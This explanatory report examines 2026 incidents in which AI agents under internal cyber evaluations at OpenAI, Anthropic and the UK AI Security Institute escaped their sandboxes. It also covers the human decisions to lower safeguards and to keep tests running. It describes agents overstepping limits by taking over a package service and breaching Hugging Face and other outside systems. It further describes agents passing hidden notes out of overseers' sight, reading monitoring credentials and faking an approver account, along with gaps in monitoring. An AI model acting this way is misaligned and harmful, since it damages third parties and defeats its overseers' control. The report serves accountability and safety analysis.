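# Written authorization and independent review for lowering safeguards in internal AI tests

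## What does it mean to weaken containment during an internal test, and why is it done?

AI developers test their strongest models before release, and for some of those tests they switch off some of the public version's safeguards because the safeguards hide what the model can do. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the computer systems of outside organizations during such tests. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared these incidents to a test flight that crashes into people who were never aboard.

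### Agents, evaluations and barriers

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected by software to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can act, look at the result and act again, sometimes for hours. A capability evaluation is a scored set of tasks that measures what a model can do. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. ExploitGym's 898 tasks test whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret text on a simulated machine and the agent has to break in and fetch it.

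The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The isolation is seldom total, because an agent that writes and runs programs needs a source of software packages. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident described a research environment that gave each run its own container and placed network controls outside it. An internal service supplied packages, so containers did not need to contact a public registry. Depending on the work, some runs were to have no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing. The systems, networks, credentials, tools, and permitted actions open to an agent in a given test make up its operational perimeter.

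A containment barrier is any measure that limits what the agent can reach or do. One such barrier is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Developers can also set limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions they place ahead of the task. Classifiers are separate models or filters that detect and block prohibited requests or actions. OpenAI's coding product Codex has a similar measure called auto-review, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. Network limits determine which addresses the sandbox can contact, and credentials (passwords and access tokens) determine which systems will accept the agent's commands. Monitoring of logs, network traffic or the model's written reasoning limits an agent only if an alarm leads a person or program to stop the run.

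A classifier is a separate program, so developers can remove it by changing the settings. Refusals are part of the model itself, so testing without them requires a different version of the model. Developers keep such versions, known as "helpful-only" models, for research. A record that says only "safeguards off" therefore does not show which safeguards were removed or reduced. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the Claude models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, whereas OpenAI (2026) said in its first account of the Hugging Face breach that its models had reduced cyber refusals and no production classifiers.

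### Why laboratories take barriers away

A model that scores zero on a hacking test while a classifier is running may be unable to do the tasks, or it may be able to do all of them but have had every attempt blocked. The developer needs to know what the model can do without the classifier, partly to decide how strong the classifier must be, and partly because anyone who steals the model or gets around the classifier will be able to use those abilities.

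OpenAI and Anthropic both say they lower safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. OpenAI wrote that it estimates "maximal cyber capabilities" by running the evaluation without production classifiers, and that it deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test concerned cyber vulnerabilities. In a later post about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) said that safeguards are lowered to measure underlying capability rather than ordinary behaviour in public products. Anthropic described the same goal and added a condition: "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

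The practice predates the 2026 incidents. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, versions without any guardrails while the two worked on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, both released in 2025. That work concerned biological misuse, where the same reasoning applies.

This reasoning justifies removing safeguards that stop the model from doing the task being measured, such as a classifier that blocks exploit-writing during a test of exploit-writing. It does not cover every barrier that was missing in 2026. A firewall, or a monitor that alerts a human when an agent contacts an address outside the sandbox, does not affect the score on the intended task. Yet Anthropic's account lists monitoring among the safeguards its models ran without.

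Anthropic's next steps suggest that a test can remove the safeguards against hacking without weakening containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations now run with this classifier, but still without the safeguards that would block hacking. A false alarm ends a run that might have succeeded. During training, a model may also learn to evade a monitor that interrupts it, and Anthropic said it modified the version it uses there for that reason.

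A second reason to weaken containment is to make tests more realistic, since a sealed test may understate what a model could do in the world. In a July 2026 evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. But greater realism also brings real systems within the agent's reach, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against that risk.

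### How a barrier becomes weaker

In the simplest case, someone deliberately turns off a classifier, or chooses a model with fewer refusals, to run a test. Whether anyone sees this as a decision depends on the baseline, the approved set of barriers and settings against which a laboratory measures changes. OpenAI acknowledged that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" that protect its public products. Each of those workloads involves a safeguard reduction that somebody ought to approve if the baseline is the public product, but not if it is the ordinary research setup. A laboratory can therefore run for months with few barriers and no decision on file, because the low setting was the default.

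A deliberate exception leaves the barrier in place but opens a gap in it for a specific purpose. The standard example is allowing internet access in a test that would otherwise be sealed, as in the UK evaluation just described. An exception is also a safeguard reduction, but it raises a separate problem because the permission covers access, while the risk lies in how the agent uses it. The institute's agents had permission to attack a simulated network and to use the internet. According to OpenAI, nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. OpenAI said in the same post that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards, which treats both as requests that somebody has to judge.

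Drift is an unintended gap between the recorded perimeter and the real one. The July incidents that Anthropic reported began with drift. Anthropic and its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, misunderstood each other about the setup, and machines that both believed were sealed had a live connection. When two organizations share a test, each may trust the other's settings without checking them. Drift also arises within one organization. OpenAI attributed accidental gaps to human error, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and people altering a system without realizing that it matters for security. Each of those changes could have passed its own review. Anthropic has found the same hazard in everyday work and is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations.

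An agent can also weaken a barrier itself. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of a shared internal service and used it to get access that no person had granted. An authorization record sets out what a reduction in safeguards permits and for how long, but no such record could have listed this change in advance. It could only have defined the perimeter, so that monitoring could check the agents' actions against it. OpenAI has since added technical controls designed to prevent workloads from modifying their own network boundaries.

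In practice, drift and agent-made changes overlap, because agents find gaps that people have left. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Investigators deciding whether an agent broke out or people left a gap will sometimes find that both are true.

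Continuing a test after a warning also weakens containment, although it changes no setting. On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Once the people in charge learn that the perimeter is not where they set it and let the test continue, they have accepted the wider perimeter, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. They have also weakened the monitoring, which served as a barrier because it could lead them to stop the run. This decision is easy to leave out of the records because it looks like doing nothing to the people making it.

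### What one removal costs

Any barrier fails some of the time, so developers use several. In a hypothetical example, three barriers each miss one harmful action in ten, and the misses are independent, meaning that an action that gets past one barrier is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The chance of a harmful action getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Removing one barrier raises the chance of getting through to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, so ten times as many harmful actions get through.

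The assumption that the barriers fail independently is doubtful. The chance that both miss is the chance that the first misses multiplied by the chance that the second misses given that the first has. If the network filter and the monitor both depend on one shared server, an agent that takes over the server may defeat both at once, which raises the second probability from 0.1 toward 1. The two barriers together let through 1 action in 20 if that probability is 0.5, and 1 in 10 if it is 1, the same as a single barrier.

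| Barriers in place (illustrative figures) | Harmful actions that get through | Number out of 10,000 | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| Two, independent | 1 in 100 | 100 | 18% |
| Two, wholly dependent on one shared service | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 88% |

The last column treats each attempt as independent of the others, which probably makes the defenses look stronger than they are. Once an agent has found a gap, the gap stays open until someone closes it, and OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned with one another. The number of runs also matters. Anthropic's July review found unauthorized access to outside systems in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. That rate is low, about one in 23,500, but it was enough to affect three organizations.

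Shared services like the one in the example exist in practice. At OpenAI, many research workloads used the same package service and credential, so a weakness there affected all of them. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Because the classifiers had been deliberately turned off, one wrong setting was enough to give an agent access to the open internet.

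It is harder to say how much protection a removed barrier would have given, but OpenAI has published one indication. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product instead of the lightweight prompts the company uses for research models. These experiments are preliminary, OpenAI ran them itself on its own test, and a model can disregard a prompt. Still, an instruction to stay within bounds takes almost no effort to add. If it doesn't change scores on the intended tasks, wanting to measure the bare model is no reason to omit it.

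### Safeguards in internal use more widely

Some critics think the problem extends well beyond a few cyber tests. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune on a 29 September briefing in Washington by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Fortune attributed the claim to both men, but the remarks it quoted about missing safeguards are Chan's. Chan said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, but did not name one. On the laboratories' response, Gioino wrote that both companies have acknowledged the gap, citing what they published in July and August about their own incidents.

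Those acknowledgements cover only evaluations, not all internal use. For other internal work, the companies describe more protection than Chan's words suggest. OpenAI says that it was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents before the breach, but that coverage of research workloads was thin. Anthropic reports monitoring its internal coding agents too, with sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous uses. These are the companies' own accounts, and Chan's broader complaint is that outsiders cannot fully trust what laboratories say about the safety of their models. Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) concludes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The critics and the companies agree about evaluations, at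 least. Looking back on the security work it had done since the spring, Anthropic wrote that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

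## Which decisions preceded the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach?

About six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. During those weeks, OpenAI staff investigated a security alert, repaired a service that the agents had taken over, and restarted the tests. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of these decisions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a shorter OpenAI post from the same day, adds some details. The table shows who OpenAI has said made each decision and what reason it has given.

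| Date (2026) | Decision | Who decided, according to OpenAI | Reason OpenAI has given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | Run ExploitGym without production safeguards and with access to a shared package service | Not stated | To measure full capability; some agents need software packages |
| Around 26 May | Carry on after a team saw disallowed internet access | Not stated | None |
| 27 June | Keep an ExploitGym run going after an alert | On-call staff "advised" it | None |
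| 5–6 July | Repair and rebuild the package service | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of the service |
| 7 July | Resume cyber evaluations | Not stated | Repairs were in place |
| 19 July | Stop the ExploitGym runs | Incident responders | They traced an alert to ExploitGym |

### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers. Several of its other choices raised the risk too, and a record that mentioned only the classifiers would have omitted them. For example, OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, on these evaluations, although it already used them on many training runs.

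In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the security experts who built ExploitGym suspected a few of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It also gave some agents far more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, than its customers can use. Including very hard tasks and allowing more reasoning both help to find the limit of a model's ability. But agents that were stuck and had plenty of time looked for other ways to finish, and 93% of the tasks they discussed among themselves came from the unsolved 198. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

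An internal service, JFrog's Artifactory, supplied packages to the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet access, but Artifactory could connect to the internet. OpenAI wrote that its network rules balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox.

Some OpenAI engineers understood the general danger. In a public talk about sandboxes on 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, warned that models might try to take control of their machine in an overzealous attempt to help, according to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*. He argued for microVMs, small virtual machines that separate an agent more firmly from the computer it runs on. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for all workloads in the affected research environment only on 20 July, which implies that some had been running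 without them. But stronger virtual machines alone would not have closed the route through the package service.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need live access to such a service. They could have asked a person, or another agent, to put the packages in a read-only location. This would probably have slowed the research, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone considered it. Keirstead also thought that nobody had been monitoring the environment beyond recording the models' output. He was speaking before OpenAI published its technical report, and he overstated the lack of monitoring, because a security tool raised an alert in June.

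### The sighting in May

Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, told the Black Hat security conference in August that the events began on 7 May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described what began that day as testing. For *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) checked the video and found that the speakers meant a training run. An authorization rule that covered only evaluations would therefore have missed the work in which this behavior developed.

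Within a week, agents in these training runs were leaving notes for one another on the package service, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared credential OpenAI had given them was enough to do this without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet through the service. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access.

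The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. OpenAI itself has said only that a team saw the agents had this access, and the team may not have understood how they got it. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whether the team wrote anything down or whom it told.

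The team may also have regarded the episode as routine. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. People who see escapes regularly may fix each one and move on. That is a guess about this team, because OpenAI has published nothing about its reasoning.

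On 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting, OpenAI started training another experimental model. Willison noted that OpenAI described it as "highly persistent", and that it could use the package service and the notes earlier models had left there. This was probably the model behind most of the breach, because OpenAI describes that model in similar terms and wrote that it was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

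If so, continuing after May left a gap open and also gave the model practice at getting around limits before the July tests. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings and were sometimes rewarded for it.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

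The word "advised" does not make clear who had the power to decide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, and The Next Web wrote that they "decided" this. If they only gave advice, either someone else accepted it or the run continued because nobody acted. OpenAI does not identify who received the advice or who owned the run.

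OpenAI also gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that the alert looked like normal test activity. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a responder who traced an attack to ExploitGym had an apparently harmless explanation. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research environment, not their assigned target. A responder with a written perimeter for the run could have checked whether the scanning fell outside it. OpenAI doesn't mention that the responders had one.

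The staff also seem to have missed how much access the agents had gained. On the evening of 26 June, agents had taken administrator control of the package service and created accounts for themselves. According to OpenAI, responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. The people on call therefore judged the run on incomplete information, and the agents kept control of the service for eight more days.

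### The outage, the repairs and the restart

Heavy activity by the agents took down the package service late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident, the first mentioned in OpenAI's account. They found an unauthorized account and other changes that pointed to administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the known route to administrator access and restricted the requests agents could make. It brought a rebuilt service online and reported the flaw to JFrog.

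An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and incident responders had identified it on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI has not said whether nobody passed the information on to those leaders or they received it in a form that hid its importance.

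Axios, reporting on the Black Hat talk, wrote that OpenAI "cleared the message board" during the repairs, but OpenAI's August post called the clearing a side effect of the rebuild. The post's account fits better with leaders not knowing that the board existed.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not identify who made the decision, either in its technical report, which covers the restart in one sentence, or in its post, where it wrote "we restarted". According to Axios, the speakers at Black Hat said the company believed it had fixed the problem. It had some evidence for this, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. Those failures showed that some requests no longer worked, but agents had already found several different ways to misuse the service. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked for further weaknesses before the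 restart.

It also reports no change to the test itself. The repairs it lists all concern the package service and its credentials. As far as its account shows, the agents went back to the same unsolved tasks, with the same large reasoning budgets and still without chain-of-thought monitoring. They reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

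The events of May, June and July together showed agents repeatedly misusing the same service for about six weeks. Restarting after two days was a reasonable decision for someone who knew only about the outage and saw a software flaw and a patch for it. The published record suggests that the leaders handling the outage were closer to this view than to seeing the whole pattern, but it does not show whether they approved the restart.

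OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similarly narrow first view of the July breach. The company initially understood it primarily as a security issue, and later saw that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If the cause is how a model pursues its task, the model will probably look for another flaw after a security team fixes the first.

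### The breach and its discovery

Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one unit of Hugging Face's computing system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI reports no human decision about the tests during those days, because its staff did not know the breach was happening.

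OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It improved that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate may overstate how early the alert would have come. Even so, running the test without monitors looks like one of the more damaging choices in its design. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

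Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until after this, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) also noted.

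At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised another alert about unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has not said how much of the delay was spent tracing the alert and how much was spent deciding what to do.

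OpenAI discovered its role in the breach almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two while responding to a break-in. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs that day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the models. It reported by 23 July that it had stopped all workloads using the main model's family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

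### OpenAI's defense and the earlier warnings

OpenAI says it meant the agents to be isolated. In its first disclosure, it called the environment "highly isolated" and said the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. The technical report adds that the incident was an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. OpenAI also argues that the early signals are easier to read in hindsight.

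The point about unknown flaws is a fair defense of the original design, but a weaker one of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. By then, some OpenAI staff knew that agents had already used the package service to get around their limits, and nobody needed to foresee the next flaw to recognize the risk. Calling the incident an outlier is open to a similar objection, because OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and had chosen a test with tasks that might be impossible. The agents had also been messaging each other since May.

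After the breach, the research organization Epoch AI examined how foreseeable it had been. According to The Decoder's summary, Epoch AI found that the exact details were hard to predict. But independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models without their safety measures could find vulnerabilities in real software and build working exploits.

OpenAI concedes part of the criticism. In its technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios, Fortune and The Next Web quoted that sentence. But in a post published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Only the post's wording comes close to admitting a mistake, because "could have" allows that the staff acted reasonably on what they knew.

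Reporters have also described warnings that do not appear in OpenAI's timeline. The Stack quoted a Financial Times report that, after tests in which models escaped and attempted real-world damage, someone warned OpenAI its approach to training could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident". According to Reuters, as relayed by The Decoder, models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, and an agent had left notes on how to get around internal restrictions.

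OpenAI's later account of the message board makes the story about the notes credible. The other claims rest on secondhand reports that do not identify who gave or received the warnings, so the warnings cannot be linked to any particular decision. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked.

### What the published account leaves out

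In its technical report, OpenAI does not name anyone who approved running ExploitGym with safeguards disabled, or mention any written approval. Approval could still have been recorded in an internal ticket or covered by a standing rule for all cyber evaluations, since OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response processes separately. Or staff may have thought approval was unnecessary because they treated the ordinary research setup as their baseline.

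OpenAI describes two oversight bodies, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as reviewing the investigation and the repairs. It does not say whether either body knew about the test settings beforehand. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause a test and who may approve resuming it, which suggests that this was unclear in June and July.

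The report ends with a table of key events that omits the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, though the main text covers all three. OpenAI calls the events in the table "technical events", but they include other human actions, such as opening the security incident on 5 July and stopping the runs on 19 July. A reader who relied on the table would learn when OpenAI's staff fixed problems but not when they chose to continue. The August post does not mention the 27 June alert.

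Forlini pointed out that the technical report omits the prompt that researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, which a laboratory can use as they are or adapt. OpenAI did not answer her question about this, and she suggested that it might not regard changes to the prompt as a key security measure. Yet OpenAI's experiments with the prompt and software of its public product suggest that the wording can matter. The prompt would also show whether anyone had told the agents to stay within bounds.

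Forlini also found no code in the report and none of the messages that agents had left for each other before the attack. OpenAI did publish some of the agents' messages and reasoning in its post, so outsiders know what the agents were thinking when they attacked Hugging Face, sometimes word for word. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. This is the most important omission for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because outsiders don't know what the on-call staff were thinking when they let the run continue.

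Outside investigators have not filled the gap. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request, but Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* says they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and that OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. Senator Josh Hawley cited their work when he accused OpenAI of knowing about "rogue behavior" and letting the evaluations continue, but their assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of it, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out. OpenAI's own report is better evidence for part of his accusation, because it shows that some employees knew about the agents' conduct before the restart. It does not show that any one person knew about all of it.

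Hawley's subcommittee asked OpenAI to explain by 1 October why it had continued testing, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). House members had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that it ignored warning signs, as SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reported. The complaint, whose claims no court has yet tested, also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

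## What do other cases from 2026 show about recorded and unrecorded changes?

OpenAI's agents had to get past a network barrier to reach Hugging Face. In the evaluations that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular, there was no barrier, because the test machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents a connection on purpose. For eleven months, Anthropic let outside contractors use its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, because a setting meant for internal use also covered the contractors. In all three cases, someone had deliberately allowed a safeguard to be lowered, and the problem came from something that the decision did not cover.

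### A connection that neither company knew about

Anthropic's tests with Irregular involved two changes. The internet connection was unintended drift, but the cyber safeguards were left out deliberately. In a later assessment of the models' behavior, Anthropic called leaving them out standard for cybersecurity evaluations, which suggests a standing practice rather than a decision made for each test. In its July account of the incidents, Anthropic does not name anyone who approved the omission.

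The case for removing the safeguards depended on the test being properly contained, and nobody made sure it was. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped expose the problem.

Anthropic has only partly explained what each company thought the other had set up. Its own belief is clear from the prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic has said less about what Irregular believed. In its July post, it mentioned only a misunderstanding. In August, it described a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment, which places the error on Irregular's side of the setup. Neither post makes clear which company was responsible for closing the connection or checking that it was closed.

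Each company probably assumed that the other had checked the network. If Irregular had left the connection open because it thought Anthropic wanted one, Irregular would have known it was there. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes rather than culprits. Such reviews encourage people to speak openly, but they can avoid blaming individuals and still report which company was responsible for checking the network.

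The prompt is the closest thing to a written perimeter that Anthropic has described for these tests, and it was wrong. It included a claim about the network when it could have set a limit. It also did not state which systems were in scope or restrict where the model could search for the hidden text.

### How much the false statement mattered

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told they were offline and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. It later revised this assessment, concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from the models' own statements.

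Some of the evidence comes from resampling experiments, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the information it had and checked whether it acted differently. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

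Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In the original breach, it had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. In July, Anthropic had rated this breach the most serious of those it had found. A prompt with explicit limits might have prevented it.

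A correct prompt would have been a weaker protection against Mythos 5. Closing the connection would have worked in every case, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An accurate written perimeter is therefore useful to the model, but more useful to the person who has to compare it with the actual network before the test starts.

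### How Anthropic found the breaches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organizations. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed an intruder. The earliest breach dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

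That count was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had also examined OpenAI's agents, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The known total is now four incidents in seven runs, and the longest delay is about seven months. Irregular had built all four evaluations. Either the same gap stayed open from January until the summer, or similar gaps kept appearing.

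The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely in a second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. A complete list of the tests run with reduced safeguards would have shown Anthropic which transcripts to check first, though it would not have revealed the open connection.

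Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally only put a sample of transcripts through an automated review afterwards. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, because the seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity.

In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He also asked whether the companies had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He had asked Anthropic these questions in August, and he complained that its reply did not address them. He wrote that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

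Network logs are useful because a record of outside connections does not depend on what the model wrote about them. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the transcripts, one type that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. Monitors of this type caught the other incidents in the test, and the new monitors that can block an action during a run caught this behavior reliably.

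Casar also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breaches. Anthropic has since reported that, in a test, the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine one of the four incidents for themselves. METR has an agreement for access to the rest and to Anthropic's employees.

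### When both changes were deliberate

For its test of 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

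Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure is an average over seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the ten runs were therefore of Mythos 5, and the other five models took no unsanctioned actions. If the institute divided the runs equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in roughly half of its runs, though the real division may have been different. Anyone deciding whether to approve a similar test would want the rate for the model in question, because the average could badly mislead them.

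The rate may also depend heavily on the task, and the result comes from only one or two cyber challenges. The institute's summary refers to one, while its technical paper refers to two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the agent used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Many software projects rely on a second person's approval as a safeguard, but an approval has little value as a record unless the project can tell that it came from a different person.

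OpenAI judges outside testers' requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, so the institute did not make every decision behind this test alone. Anthropic likewise describes both changes as intentional. But an approver can carefully decide that agents need to download tools without ever considering whether they may open accounts or write to strangers.

Approving both changes together creates a further problem, because each safeguard can compensate for the loss of the other. A sealed network makes it reasonable to test a model without classifiers, and classifiers offer some protection when a model has internet access. Someone who judges the two requests separately could find a good reason for each and still approve a test with neither protection. That would leave only the model's own training and whatever supervision the testers provide.

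The institute reports that it declared a security incident and contained it within roughly one hour of discovering the activity. That is fast, but it excludes any time the agents were active before staff noticed. The test lasted four days, and the institute called some of the agents' activity "sustained". Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, more than two weeks after the test ended, and had not yet reviewed the transcripts, as ai.rud.is noted.

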